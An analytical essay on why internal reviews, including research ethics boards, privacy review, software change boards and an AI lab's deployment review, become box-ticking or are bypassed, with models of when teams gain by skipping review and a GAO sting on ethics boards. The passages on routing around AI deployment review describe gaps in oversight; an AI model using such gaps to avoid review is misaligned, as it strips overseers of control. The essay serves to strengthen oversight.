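# Why internal review processes become box-ticking or get routed around

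## What is an internal review, and how can one tell that it has become empty?

An internal review is a check, run by or for the organisation doing the work, that a team must pass before the work proceeds. Universities and hospitals review studies on people, companies review new products and changes to their computer systems, and AI developers review new models. Regulators often require the review and set parts of its procedure, but they usually leave the judgement to the organisation.

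### Four examples

In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB), which other countries call a research ethics committee, must approve most research on human participants. The investigator submits a study plan, and the board usually votes on it at a meeting. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), a majority of the board's members must attend, including at least one whose main concerns are nonscientific. Approval requires the votes of a majority of those present. Some research qualifies for an expedited procedure without the full meeting. According to Kutztown University's *Review of Research*, which restates the federal rule, the board may also require changes as a condition of approval, or refuse approval. If it refuses, the Code of Federal Regulations requires it to give written reasons and let the investigator respond. If it approves, the investigator may run the study,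 but in many cases the board must review it again at least once a year.

Privacy review applies much the same idea to products. After the US government accused Facebook in 2019 of violating an earlier privacy order, the company agreed to review every new or modified product, service or practice before introducing it. *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), issued by the US consumer-protection regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), requires an assessment of the risks to users' data and of the safeguards against them. It also requires a record of whether the product was approved for launch, approved on condition that the team adds safeguards, or rejected. Under the clause on reviews, Facebook decides which team submits a product and who rules on it, though designated compliance officers are responsible for the privacy programme as a whole.

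A developer who wants to change a live software system, such as the part of a bank's app that calculates fees, often needs approval from a senior manager or a change advisory board (CAB), a committee outside the development team. Elsewhere, a fellow developer approves the change. Once it is approved, the team can put it into live use. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, links this practice to segregation of duties, a common regulatory requirement that someone other than the author approve each change.

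An AI lab's deployment review determines whether staff, partners or the public may use a model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, receives a report on the results of a suite of automated tests. If the model's dangerous capabilities exceed a set threshold, the group also weighs a report on the safeguards. The group then makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board of directors oversees the decision. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), approval can cover continued development and internal use as well as deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with different precautions.

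Reviewers of all these kinds depend heavily on a description of the work, and the people who supply the description usually want a yes.

### Work that nobody examines and work that nobody sees

A review is substantive when the reviewers find problems and their findings can change what a team does. It can become empty even while every form and meeting stays in place.

Box-ticking means completing the required steps of a review without examining the risk those steps are meant to reveal. For example, an ethics board might spend its hour on the wording of a consent form and never ask whether the dose of the drug is safe. Enough members attended, the minutes record a vote, and the file is complete. Routing around means doing the work by a path the review does not cover, such as an exemption, a partner or an unrecorded change. The investigator could relabel the same trial as routine quality improvement,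 or ask a clinic elsewhere to run it. The board's diligence would then make no difference, because the trial would never reach it.

In box-ticking, reviewers receive the work but do not examine it, while in routing around, they never see it. An auditor can find box-ticking by reading the files closely, but must look elsewhere for a study that has no file. The remedies also differ and can conflict. Better-qualified reviewers do not help with work that is never sent to them. A broader rule brings in more work, but if the same few people must read all of it, each item gets less attention. DORA's list of common pitfalls in software approval includes putting every change through the same process, which prevents people from concentrating on the changes that need attention.

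Both failures can happen without bad faith. An engineer who repairs a failing system at three in the morning and never records the change has routed around the review, though colleagues are probably grateful for the repair. DORA recommends making the ordinary process fast and reliable enough to handle emergency changes too, and cases like this are one reason to do so.

Some cases are hard to classify. Many organisations begin with a self-assessment, in which the team under review completes a risk questionnaire or rates its own risk. If a team wrongly rates its project "low risk" and the project therefore skips review, that amounts to routing around the review. If the reviewers receive the rating and accept it unread, they are box-ticking. An exception is recorded permission to proceed without meeting a requirement. It need not be a failure of either kind, since somebody saw the gap and accepted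 it, but they may have done so without thought. The FTC order tries to prevent this by requiring Facebook, where a product presents a material risk, to list the known safeguards it did not adopt and give a reason for each.

Someone also has to enforce the limits of what a review covers. OpenAI ordinarily asks for no additional safety measures when it fine-tunes or distils a model (distilling means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs) from one it has already judged to be below its "High" capability threshold, unless there is reason to suspect a significant jump in capability. This is reasonable, given how many variants a lab produces. The Safety Advisory Group, rather than the team that wants to release the model, makes the final decision in doubtful cases, but it can only decide the cases that someone brings to it.

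Box-ticking and routing around a review both prevent reviewers from finding problems. Reviewers can also find a problem and be overruled. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the leadership may reject, so a careful finding could in principle change nothing. An organisation may have good reasons to let its executives make the final decision. But reviewers who expect to be overruled every time have little reason to keep looking for problems, so routinely overruling them may well lead to box-ticking.

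### Why a high approval rate does not prove that a review is empty

The easiest thing to measure is how often reviewers approve what they review. Change advisory boards at a sample of British financial firms approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*. HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) adds that in some firms the board had never rejected one. On their own, such figures establish very little about whether a review has become empty, as an invented example shows.

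Suppose Board A and Board B each receive 100 proposals, 20 of them initially dangerous, and each board approves 95. The teams submitting to Board A know what its members will ask, so they repair 15 of the dangerous proposals before the vote, and the board rejects the other 5. The teams submitting to Board B repair nothing, and its members reject 5 harmless proposals over missing paperwork and approve the rest. Board A therefore approves no dangerous proposals, while Board B approves all 20, about one in five of its approvals.

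A little algebra shows where the information goes missing. Let *d* be the number of proposals that begin dangerous, *r* the number that teams repair in advance, *s* the number of dangerous proposals that the board stops, and *h* the number of harmless ones that it rejects. Then, out of 100 proposals:

- approved = 100 − *s* − *h*
- dangerous and released = *d* − *r* − *s*

Board A approves 100 − 5 − 0 = 95 proposals and releases 20 − 15 − 5 = 0 dangerous ones. Board B also approves 100 − 0 − 5 = 95, but releases 20 − 0 − 0 = 20 dangerous ones. The approval count doesn't depend on *d* or *r*, and it subtracts *s* and *h* alike, so a useful refusal counts the same as a pointless one. A low approval rate is no better as evidence. If Board B rejected 30 harmless proposals, it would approve only 70 and look strict, but still release all 20 dangerous ones.

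It is unclear how much of Board A's favourable record is due to the board. The teams may have made the 15 early repairs because they expected hard questions, in which case the board deserves credit for dealing with all 20 dangerous proposals, and abolishing it would be a serious mistake. Or the teams may be careful and would have made those repairs anyway, which would reduce the board's contribution to 5. The board's files cannot settle this, because one would have to know what the same teams do when no board will review their work.

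The approval rate is informative once one knows how many dangerous proposals reached the vote. If 20 did, and the board rejected only 5 proposals in total, it approved at least 15 dangerous ones.

### Better signs, and what each can miss

The benefits of a review are hard to measure because the harms it prevents never happen. According to the University of Pennsylvania's AEREO project, which studies the oversight of research ethics, researchers know a good deal about the burdens of ethics boards but little about their benefits, partly because it is easier to document a harm that occurred than to show that a board averted one. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the two responsible US agencies had not assessed the boards' effectiveness, largely because they had not worked out how to do so. The GAO's suggestions included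 peer audits of board meetings and decisions, surveys of board members, investigators and participants, and mock protocols.

A mock protocol is one form of seeded test, in which someone submits a known defect or a sham proposal to see whether the reviewers catch it. Undercover GAO investigators once did this to ethics boards. The advantage is that the tester knows the right answer in advance. If Board A examines what it receives, it should catch a dangerous sham, while Board B would approve one whose paperwork was in order. Small tests prove less than they appear to, because a board that catches all ten planted defects could still, at the usual 95% confidence level, be missing about a quarter of defects of that kind. Testers can plant only the defects they think of, and reviewers who suspect a test may read more carefully than usual. Because the sham is submitted through the proper channel,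 even a perfect score doesn't show whether other work bypasses review.

Changes made because of review are another good sign. An auditor can compare what a team submitted with what the reviewers approved, and ask whether the differences bear on the risk. Counting changes would overrate a board that makes only trivial corrections. It would also underrate Board A, since any influence it had came mostly before the vote, so the auditor needs to ask teams what they altered or abandoned beforehand. Their answers are not fully reliable, as people may credit the review with a change they had already planned. Abandoned work is especially easy to miss. The FTC order requires a description of each reviewed product that Facebook went on to implement, so an idea that a team quietly dropped after an awkward question might leave little trace in the record.

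To detect routing around, an auditor can look for work that never went through the review. This requires a second list that the reviewers did not compile, such as the log of changes to a live system, an institution's published studies, or the record of which staff have used which model. Anything on that list without a matching review needs an explanation. Often the rules exempt the work, so an auditor who treats every unmatched item as evasion will waste a lot of time. The more serious weakness is that the second list has gaps of its own. For example, work that a partner carried out may appear in none of the organisation's records. Even a perfect match shows only that everything on the list went through the review, which could also be true of Board B.

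Harm after approval is the measure closest to what people care about. Software teams track the change failure rate, the share of changes that cause an incident or need to be repaired or undone. The measure works there because changes are frequent and failures tend to show up quickly. It is much weaker where harm is rare or slow to appear. If a board approves 95 studies and none of them hurts anyone, the true rate of harm could still be about 3%, by the same statistical reasoning as before. OpenAI designed its framework around harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and nobody can evaluate a review by waiting to count those. A low rate of harm may also reflect careful teams or a run of low-risk proposals. The measure also misses good work that the review refused, since nobody observes what a rejected proposal would have done.

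The last sign is that decisions are reversed under pressure, as when a refusal becomes an approval or a condition disappears after a call from a senior manager or as a launch date approaches. An evaluator can check whether any new evidence arrived in between. Many reversals are proper, and the right of reply that US rules give investigators would be pointless if a board could never change its mind. Checking requires a record of both the original view and the final one. OpenAI commits to documenting the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and lets employees request a summary of the group's recommendation on a model's capability level, with limits for highly sensitive information. But pressure that works early leaves no reversal to find, because a reviewer who expects to be overruled may never write the objection down. A record without reversals is therefore equally consistent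 with a board whose refusals everybody respects and one that has stopped refusing. Confidential interviews with the reviewers are probably the best way to tell which is the case.

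## Why do organisations keep reviews that change little, and why do teams avoid them?

Many organisations neither fix nor drop reviews that change little, even though these reviews take up people's time. Sociologists have given several reasons for this, most of which concern how the review looks to outsiders. Economists have focused more on what reviewers know and what teams stand to gain, and their reasoning also helps explain why some work never reaches a reviewer.

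### Reviews that organisations keep for the sake of outsiders

Meyer and Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many of their departments and procedures because society regards them as proper. A hospital with an ethics board looks responsible even if the board has never caught a problem. Public opinion, the law and the courts' ideas of negligence all push organisations towards such procedures. Having them gives an organisation legitimacy, which brings in money and helps it survive. Meyer and Rowan called these procedures "myths", meaning that people take their value for granted without checking how they affect the work.

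A general procedure fits many particular cases badly, and different outsiders want incompatible things. An organisation could refuse to adopt the procedure, but it would lose support. It could admit that the procedure does not suit the work, or promise to reform it, but either would discredit its current arrangement. Enforcing the procedure closely would create a record of every case it does not fit. Meyer and Rowan thought that organisations usually settle for decoupling, a gap between their formal rules and what their people do. The rules stay in place, while staff do the work as they think best and resolve conflicts informally.

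Decoupling can last only if nobody looks too closely. Managers assume that staff are doing their jobs properly, and people overlook anomalies. Inspection would call that good faith into question, so organisations inspect as little as they can and make the inspections they cannot avoid ceremonial. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees often accept credentials at face value, because that is more comfortable than checking. Meyer and Rowan did not regard this as fraud. They thought people who trust one another often work hard behind the scenes to make things come out right. They took no position on whether decoupled organisations do worse overall.

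Their paper supports its argument with illustrations, but the argument could be tested. If it is right, organisations in the same industry should have reviews that look alike on paper but differ widely in practice, and the gap between paper and practice should be widest where results are hard to judge. Customers and governments can inspect each car that a factory makes, for example, but nobody can easily discredit a high-school graduate in court. By the same reasoning, a review of banking software, where mistakes tend to show up quickly, should be more closely tied to the actual work than a review of research ethics. Organisations should also avoid collecting data that would show whether their reviews work. The GAO's finding that federal agencies had not assessed the effectiveness of ethics boards fits this prediction, though the difficulty of measuring averted harm could also explain it.

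A gap between policy and practice can arise without anyone planning it. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. It found that firms under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where a firm did not coordinate its response centrally, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes emerged. These are different problems, but an outsider who looks only at the files may not be able to tell whether an executive wants a review to have no effect or several departments have each interpreted the policy differently.

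Meyer and Rowan mostly treated outside rules as imposed on organisations. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, argued that organisations also help decide what those rules mean. *Organizations and Law*, a guide to her articles by the podcast Talking About Organizations, explains that her work began with US civil rights law, which banned employment discrimination without clearly defining it. When a law is vague, focuses on procedure and is weakly enforced, employers have to decide for themselves what counts as compliance. Many create symbolic structures that show attention to the law, such as an office, a policy or a complaints procedure.

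*Rivers of Law and Contested Terrain* (Edelman, 2004) traces the history of one of these structures, the internal grievance procedure. Before the civil rights movement it existed mainly in unionised workplaces, but it eventually spread to more than 80% of American workplaces. Personnel and legal professionals recommended grievance procedures as protection against lawsuits, although nobody had data to support this and the courts did not yet accept the procedures as a defence. Later research suggested that they did not reduce the risk of a lawsuit. In 1986 the Supreme Court suggested that an effective procedure might bear on an employer's liability for sexual harassment, and in 1998 it held that employees were obliged to use the internal procedure before going to court. By then the procedure did protect employers, largely because so many people had believed that it would.

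According to Edelman, some employers investigated complaints seriously while others ran sham investigations, and the courts tended to credit both because they seldom looked beyond the form of the process. An employer that gets the same legal protection from either has little financial reason to pay for the better one. The people who handled complaints also depended on loyalty to the organisation for their careers, and they tended to recast discrimination as a clash of personalities or poor management. One can predict from this, but not from Meyer and Rowan, that reviewers will gradually turn legal questions into managerial ones and that the official standard will drift towards whatever organisations already do. If so, a regulator who uses "industry practice" as the standard may be measuring firms against their own habits.

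In *The Audit Society* (1997), which drew mainly on British examples, the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors cannot re-examine all the work of a large organisation, so they check its controls instead, such as whether a procedure exists and whether the right person signed. The audit then becomes a ritual that reassures people but gives them little information about the work. On Meyer and Rowan's account, staff would carry on much as before behind such a ritual. Power thought that the audit could also change the work, because people start to favour tasks that leave a record an auditor can check. A privacy team, for example, might come to spend more time documenting its assessments than making them. Power also expected people to respond to a failed audit by demanding more auditing, so a scandal could lead to more paperwork without closer examination of the work. The book is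 less persuasive about how common these effects are than about how they arise.

### Rules that miss their purpose and dangers that come to seem normal

A review can also fail when everyone follows the rules. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, pointed out that growing demands for accountability and transparency push organisations to do what their policies say. They therefore drew attention to cases where people carry out a policy faithfully but it does not serve its purpose. Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, distinguished this "means–ends" decoupling from "policy–practice" decoupling, in which people do not do what the policy says.

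Suppose a company sends each of its suppliers a security questionnaire with 200 questions. Its reviewers read all the answers and turn away suppliers who fall short. Then attackers get in through a supplier's maintenance contractor, which none of the questions covered. An auditor who compared the policy with what the reviewers did would find nothing wrong. To discover the problem, somebody would have to check whether suppliers who passed the review went on to have fewer breaches than those who failed it. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) similarly argues that researchers studying corporate social responsibility need to examine what companies' programmes do for society and the environment, not only whether companies carry them out.

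The effect of outside pressure should therefore depend on which gap is present. Closer enforcement should reduce harm if staff are ignoring a sound rule, but if they are following a useless one, it will improve the compliance figures without reducing harm. Useless rules probably survive longest where outsiders struggle to see what organisations do, trace its effects and measure the results.

A review that starts out serious can also decline over several years. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described such a case in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber rings that were supposed to seal a joint in a booster rocket. Engineers had found damage to such rings as early as 1981, although the design assumed there would be none. They analysed the damage, concluded that the remaining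 safety margin was large enough, and took this conclusion through a formal review before later flights. Each acceptance served as a precedent for the next. On the eve of the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather, and their managers reversed the advice.

Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. People accept a small departure from the standard, nothing terrible happens, and the departure becomes the new standard. In Vaughan's account, most of those involved believed the risk was acceptable and were following their organisation's rules, and the launch schedule influenced what seemed reasonable to them.

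The paperwork for exceptions should show such a drift. A firm might let its teams keep customers' location data for 30 days. A team asks for 35, and the reviewers agree. The next team asks for 40 and cites the earlier decision. After eight such requests the limit is 70 days, more than twice the original, though no reviewer ever agreed to more than five extra days. An auditor has to compare the latest request with the original limit to find the problem, because each request looks minor next to the one before it. Vaughan's evidence comes from one case, which people chose to study because it ended in disaster. It therefore cannot establish how often the small exceptions that organisations grant all the time lead to harm.

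### Why a reviewer with a veto may sign anyway

Even a reviewer who cares about the risk may approve work without examining it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explained this by distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information. For example, shareholders formally control a company's board, but top executives may dominate it, and those executives often rubber-stamp projects their own divisions propose.

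In their model, a superior and a subordinate (here, a reviewer and a team) each try to learn about a set of possible projects, and the team then makes a recommendation. A reviewer who has learned enough picks the project she prefers. One who has not learned enough follows the recommendation, because she might otherwise pick something worse. Let *B* be the value to the reviewer of her preferred project, *R* the chance that she learns enough to judge, and *T* the chance that the team does. Let *a* be the share of *B* that she gets, on average, from the team's favourite project. Leaving aside the cost of her own effort, she can expect:

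*R* × *B* + (1 − *R*) × *T* × *a* × *B*

Suppose *B* is 100, *T* is 0.9 and *a* is 0.6. If the reviewer learns enough in half of all cases, her expected value is 50 + 27 = 77. If her workload grows and she learns enough in only a tenth of cases, her expected value drops to 10 + 48.6 = 58.6. The share of decisions in which she simply adopts the team's recommendation rises from 45% to 81%, even though she has the same right to refuse as before.

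According to Aghion and Tirole, a superior investigates less when she has too many subordinates, when she has little at stake, or when the team is well informed and its aims are close to hers. Relying on such a team is sensible but leaves her exposed if the team changes. The sooner a product will become obsolete, the more likely she is to approve it after a cursory look. Company directors and outside thesis examiners are in a similar position if they get involved only once the document is finished, since by then they usually have to accept it. A team whose aims differ from the reviewer's may therefore gain by submitting late, though lateness can arouse suspicion. It may also withhold information that would help her investigate.

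These predictions concern the reviewer's workload more than the organisation's reputation. If Aghion and Tirole are right, the same board should overrule more teams in a quiet month than in a busy one, even though outsiders expect the same of it in both. As Aghion and Tirole noted, counting overruled proposals would miss the ones teams never made, much as the approval rate missed Board A's early repairs.

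The basic model slightly overstates how inevitable approval is, because it assumes that the team's favourite project never leaves the reviewer worse off than no project. Many reviews exist because some proposals would do serious harm. Suppose that a harmless proposal is worth 10 to the reviewer and a dangerous one costs her 100. If 5% of proposals are dangerous, approving one unread is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 on average, so she signs. If 10% are dangerous, approval is worth −1 on average and she should refuse. The threshold is about 9%. A reviewer who knows nothing about a particular proposal will therefore approve it only when dangerous proposals are fairly rare, which is probably the usual situation.

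She can still use her veto effectively by demanding evidence. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole describe a superior who knows that one of the possible projects would harm her but not which one. She refuses to approve anything until the subordinate discloses evidence that rules out the harmful project. This works only if she can verify the evidence herself. In the example with 5% dangerous proposals, suppose every harmless proposal can pass a checkable test and no dangerous one can. If she insists on seeing the result, she approves only harmless proposals, and the average value rises from 4.5 to 9.5 without her having to investigate the proposals herself. Real tests don't separate proposals so perfectly, and somebody has to pay for them, but the example shows why it matters so much what evidence a team must submit before the vote.

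Closer scrutiny has a drawback in this model, because a team that expects the reviewer to overrule it puts less effort into finding good projects. Aghion and Tirole conclude that an organisation can benefit from keeping its managers somewhat overloaded. This may not hold for every kind of review. They contrast their model with cases in which everyone knows in advance what the wrong action is, such as embezzlement or cheating on taxes, where more monitoring leads to better behaviour. Skipping a compulsory review seems closer to those cases, at least when the rule is clear.

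### When it pays a team to avoid review

Leave ethics aside for a moment and consider a team that thinks only about its own costs. If it submits its work, it loses time and runs some risk of refusal. If it routes around the review, it saves both but may get caught. Avoiding the review pays when:

(days of delay × cost per day) + (chance of refusal × loss from refusal) > (chance of detection × penalty)

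Suppose a review takes 10 days, each day of delay costs the team $50,000, and there is a 5% chance of a refusal that would cost it $2 million. Submitting then costs $500,000 + $100,000 = $600,000 on average. If the team skips the review, it has a 2% chance of getting caught and paying a $5 million penalty, so skipping costs $100,000 on average. These figures are invented, but a team that faced anything like them would be strongly tempted to skip the review.

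The organisation might speed up the review, look harder for work that skipped it, or do both:

| Length of review | Chance of detection | Cost of submitting | Cost of avoiding | Cheaper for the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 2% | $600,000 | $100,000 | Avoid |
| 1 day | 2% | $150,000 | $100,000 | Avoid |
| 10 days | 4% | $600,000 | $200,000 | Avoid |
| 1 day | 4% | $150,000 | $200,000 | Submit |

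Cutting the delay from ten days to one removes $450,000 of the cost of submitting, but avoiding review is still cheaper for the team. Doubling the detection rate alone helps even less, but doing both would make submitting the cheaper choice. To change the team's decision, the organisation would have to catch more than 12% of evaders with a ten-day review, but only more than 3% with a one-day review. A faster review therefore needs much less enforcement, but still needs some.

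Even if the review were instant, a team with the original 2% chance of being caught would be indifferent between going through it and avoiding it, because the risk of refusal alone costs the team $100,000. The organisation can't remove that risk altogether without giving up the power to refuse. It could raise the penalty instead, but at 2% detection the penalty would have to exceed $30 million to deter the team from avoiding a ten-day review. Few teams could pay that much and few managers would impose it, so teams wouldn't expect to face the penalty and it would deter very little.

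The calculation also counts only the team's own losses. If the unreviewed product harms customers, they and the rest of the organisation bear most of the loss. A choice that does the team little harm may therefore do serious harm overall, which is a large part of why the review is compulsory.

Many people submit their work for review even when they could easily avoid it. They may think it right, their profession may expect it, or they may want a second opinion on a difficult problem. On the original figures, we would expect every team to avoid the review, so an organisation in which most teams submit is relying on something other than fear of detection. Heavier penalties might weaken this willingness to submit if staff took them as a sign of distrust. Willingness is also limited, because staff will put only so much effort into following rules. Researchers call this limit a compliance budget.

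The model also leaves out honest disagreement about risk. A team that believes its product is harmless will think any refusal is a mistake by the reviewers, and may think that avoiding review saves everyone a pointless delay. Sometimes the team will be right. Better evidence might settle the disagreement, but a higher chance of being caught would only make the team comply without changing its mind.

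Teams may also avoid a review because they doubt that the rule applies to them. In the example of the one-day review, 4% detection was just enough to make submission worthwhile. If the team thinks there is only an even chance that the rule covers its project, the expected penalty falls from $200,000 to $100,000. Submitting still costs $150,000, so avoidance pays again, and the vague rule has cancelled the benefit of doubling detection. Such a team may not think it is evading anything. Vagueness lets it decide that the review was meant for somebody else, just as, on Edelman's account, it lets an employer decide what compliance means.

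### How an empty rule can become a real one

Formal rules can still matter when a company sets up a review for show. Someone has to run the review, and that person may take the job seriously. It also produces a text that an employee can quote in an argument with a manager. Meyer and Rowan themselves thought that public displays of commitment mattered, because people who make them often go on to make the arrangement work.

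The history of grievance procedures gives this reply limited support. Research that Edelman cites suggests that the procedures may have led employees to file more complaints internally, so at least some people treated them as real. After 1998, an employee who ignored the procedure could damage her own case in court. But the procedure gained this legal force whether or not the employer investigated complaints properly, so it could have serious consequences without leading anyone to examine the problem it was meant to address.

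Pressure that reaches daily practice seems more promising. *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces*, by Kalev and Dobbin, describes compliance reviews in which federal officials survey an employer's practices and request changes if these are inconsistent with affirmative-action orders. Kalev and Dobbin remark that this may look like the ideal way to enforce a law to a sociologist who believes that routines shape behaviour. It is also fragile, because a president can make such reviews less intense more easily than he can change case law.

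A review that changes little may therefore be worth keeping if somebody is likely to demand more of it later. A new manager or regulator can build on its existing staff and legal basis, which is usually easier than starting from nothing. Until then, though, outsiders may assume that because the review exists, they don't need to check for themselves, and in that case the organisation might be safer without it.

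## Does research ethics review work, and how do researchers get past it?

In *Human Subjects Research*, Kutz (2009) listed for Congress what a US ethics board must find before it approves a protocol, the full plan of a study. The study must minimise the risks to participants, and the remaining risks must be reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge gained. Researchers must also obtain informed consent and protect participants' privacy. The board needs at least five members from varied backgrounds, including people competent to judge the research.

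Even when something goes wrong, it is hard to tell how much protection ethics review provides. In 2002 a 47-year-old man died in a Texas trial of an antipsychotic drug after 22 days of fever, severe diarrhoea, a rapid heartbeat and kidney failure. The drug's warning label listed some of these effects, but the board had not made sure that participants heard about them. The lead researcher had also repeatedly left a man with no US licence to practise medicine in charge of the trial. A better board might have prevented the death, or the participant might have read a franker consent form, enrolled anyway and received the same poor care. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) reports that boards' effectiveness is difficult to evaluate partly because they are only one of several parties responsible for protecting participants.

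### What studies of ethics boards have measured

Most researchers who study the boards have therefore measured how they operate, which is easier. Abbott and Grady's 2011 review of 43 published studies of US boards, as quoted in Spellecy and May's *More Than Cheating* (2012), found that boards differ in how they apply the federal rules, how long they take and what they decide. Trials that run at several hospitals make the differences easy to see, because many boards receive the same protocol. Boards have disagreed about whether a study needs a full meeting or only a quick review by the chair, whether a child must agree to take part, and whether the study should go ahead at all. In one study of research on children, some board chairs judged risks in ways that contradicted the available data or the regulations themselves.

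Disagreement between boards shows that something is wrong, but not what. If seven boards approve a protocol and three refuse it, either seven have let a bad study through or three have blocked a good one, unless local conditions explain the difference. Spellecy and May accept that they sometimes do, since state laws, institutions' policies and local ethical concerns vary. Even if all ten boards agreed, they could have overlooked the same danger. Finding out which boards were right would require knowing what happened to the participants. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) reports that Abbott and Grady themselves concluded that data on the risks participants experience would help.

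Nicholls and colleagues searched more widely and found the same gap. They examined 198 studies published between 1979 and 2014, of which 147 covered administrative processes and only seven studied research participants. Sixteen discussed the quality or effectiveness of boards' decisions, but none defined these terms precisely enough to measure. No study was a controlled trial of a review procedure, so nobody could tell from this literature whether a longer form or a larger committee makes participants safer.

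*Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* summarises a study by Lidz and colleagues, who documented 104 protocol reviews by 20 panels at 10 large medical institutions. The panels asked for changes to the consent document in 88% of cases. In half of the reviews they did not compare risks with benefits, although the rules require a finding on this. When a study carried more than minimal risk, 21% of reviews did not address ways to reduce it. Members may have considered these points while reading at home and seen nothing to argue about. Still, the results are what one would expect if boards spend their time on the consent document, which anybody can edit. In 1996 the GAO reported that some boards spent only a minute or two on each review, often mostly on the consent form.

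An ethics committee's requests for revisions are more informative than its refusals. *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* reports that one committee in Thailand refused only 2% of the clinical studies it received between 2010 and 2013, but asked for revisions in the 85% that it approved and commented on the methods of more than 90%. These figures don't show how many of the comments made participants safer.

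### Boards that charge fees, and the officials who inspect them

Boards traditionally belonged to the university or hospital where the research took place. In *Regulating Human Research* (2020), the sociologist Sarah Babb describes how committees of academics gave way to what she calls compliance bureaucracies, offices where specialised staff interpret and apply the federal rules. She regards this as an adaptation to the way Americans govern, and thinks it also helped create a profitable review industry. Trained staff probably know the regulations better than a professor who attends one meeting a month, but that knowledge does not qualify them to judge whether a dose is dangerous. Edelman's work on personnel managers also suggests that compliance staff may gradually come to equate good records with protection.

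Independent boards, which are not part of any organisation that conducts or sponsors research, reviewed 25% of US research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021, according to GAO. Over the same period, mergers, some linked to private equity investment, reduced the number of independent boards. According to Arnold Ventures' *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight*, a brief that argues for stricter oversight, two companies, Advarra and WCG, review all but a small fraction of the drug trials that go to for-profit boards. Federal policy may bring independent boards more work. Since 2020, research that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) supports at more than one institution has had to use a single board, and independent boards have the most experience of reviewing research for several institutions.

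Lemmens and Elliott (2006), in *Research Ethics Boards*, object that a for-profit board is in a client–provider relationship with the company whose study it reviews. They consider this especially dangerous when the company can take its next study to another board. They are replying to members of a for-profit board, and point out that a few well-run boards would not remove the conflict. They concede that academic committees have conflicts too, since a university that refuses its researchers' studies may lose grants. The growth of fee-paid boards does not by itself show that they are more lenient. Experiments that change who pays the checker, as economists have done with auditors, give more direct evidence about whether payment affects leniency.

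Two federal agencies inspect the boards. HHS's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) covers research the department conducts or supports, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers drugs, medical devices and other products it regulates. Together they oversee about 2,300 US boards, run by some 1,800 organisations. OHRP told the GAO that it aims for three or four routine inspections a year, and at that rate it would need at least 450 years to visit every organisation once. PharmTech (2023) reported that the FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021, or about 13% of the boards that review drugs and devices. Inspectors check whether a board followed the regulations, so Arnold Ventures complains that a board could pass while approving studies that put patients at unreasonable risk. This is the "means–ends" gap that organisational sociologists describe.

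Federal regulators have responded unevenly since 2023. In 2024 the FDA found that independent boards reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it selected for inspection. These figures overstate the gap in oversight, because a few large boards can account for thousands of studies, and inspecting one of them covers a lot of research. The FDA now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years. OHRP told the GAO in December 2025 that it was still developing a new way to choose which boards to inspect, and that staff cuts were slowing the work.

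GAO had also asked the two agencies to bring people together to examine ways of measuring whether boards protect participants, and to put them into practice "as appropriate". A federal advisory committee, SACHRP, recommended common definitions, new tools and grant funding for research on the question. In October 2024 a panel of experts discussed four possible approaches at a public meeting. GAO has closed the recommendation as implemented because the discussions met its intent, even though HHS adopted none of the approaches.

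### The invented device and the invented board

Between January 2008 and March 2009, GAO investigators tried to get a fictitious medical device through ethics review. They created a company with phony officials and a mailbox for an address. Its product was supposed to help women heal after surgery, and it matched several of the FDA's examples of devices posing a "significant risk". The investigators, who had no expertise in the subject, wrote a vague protocol from material they found online. They forged a medical licence and a CV for the researcher, then approached three independent boards that asked for less initial paperwork than others. They communicated with the boards only by email or fax.

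ProPublica's *Reports show weaknesses in oversight of clinical trials* identifies one of the boards as Coast IRB in Colorado. Coast asked for a consent form that someone with a fifth-grade reading level could understand, and once it had one, its members voted unanimously to approve the study. Their minutes described the device as "probably very safe". The investigators had told Coast that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale, and the members took this as proof that they needn't assess the risk any further. A quick search of the FDA's online database would have turned up no such clearance. The members also never asked to see the animal studies that the protocol mentioned.

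Another board did ask for the animal results. The third wanted the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions, and asked about the timing and location of the tests. The investigators decided they could not invent convincing answers and withdrew the protocol from both boards. An employee of one board later called it "junk", and a member of the other said it was the riskiest thing he had seen there and that the board had voted unanimously against it. These two boards examined the study closely but took the identity of the people behind it on trust, and none of the three questioned the forged licence or the CV.

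The investigators also set up a board of their own. They gave it a website, advertised "Fast Approval!" and waited. A real company sent them a protocol, hoping to add one of its clinics to a continuing trial that involved invasive surgery, and five others made enquiries. Because the trial was privately funded and used no product that the FDA regulates, the imaginary board could have approved the new site without registering with anyone. (The investigators told the company they could not help and destroyed its documents.)

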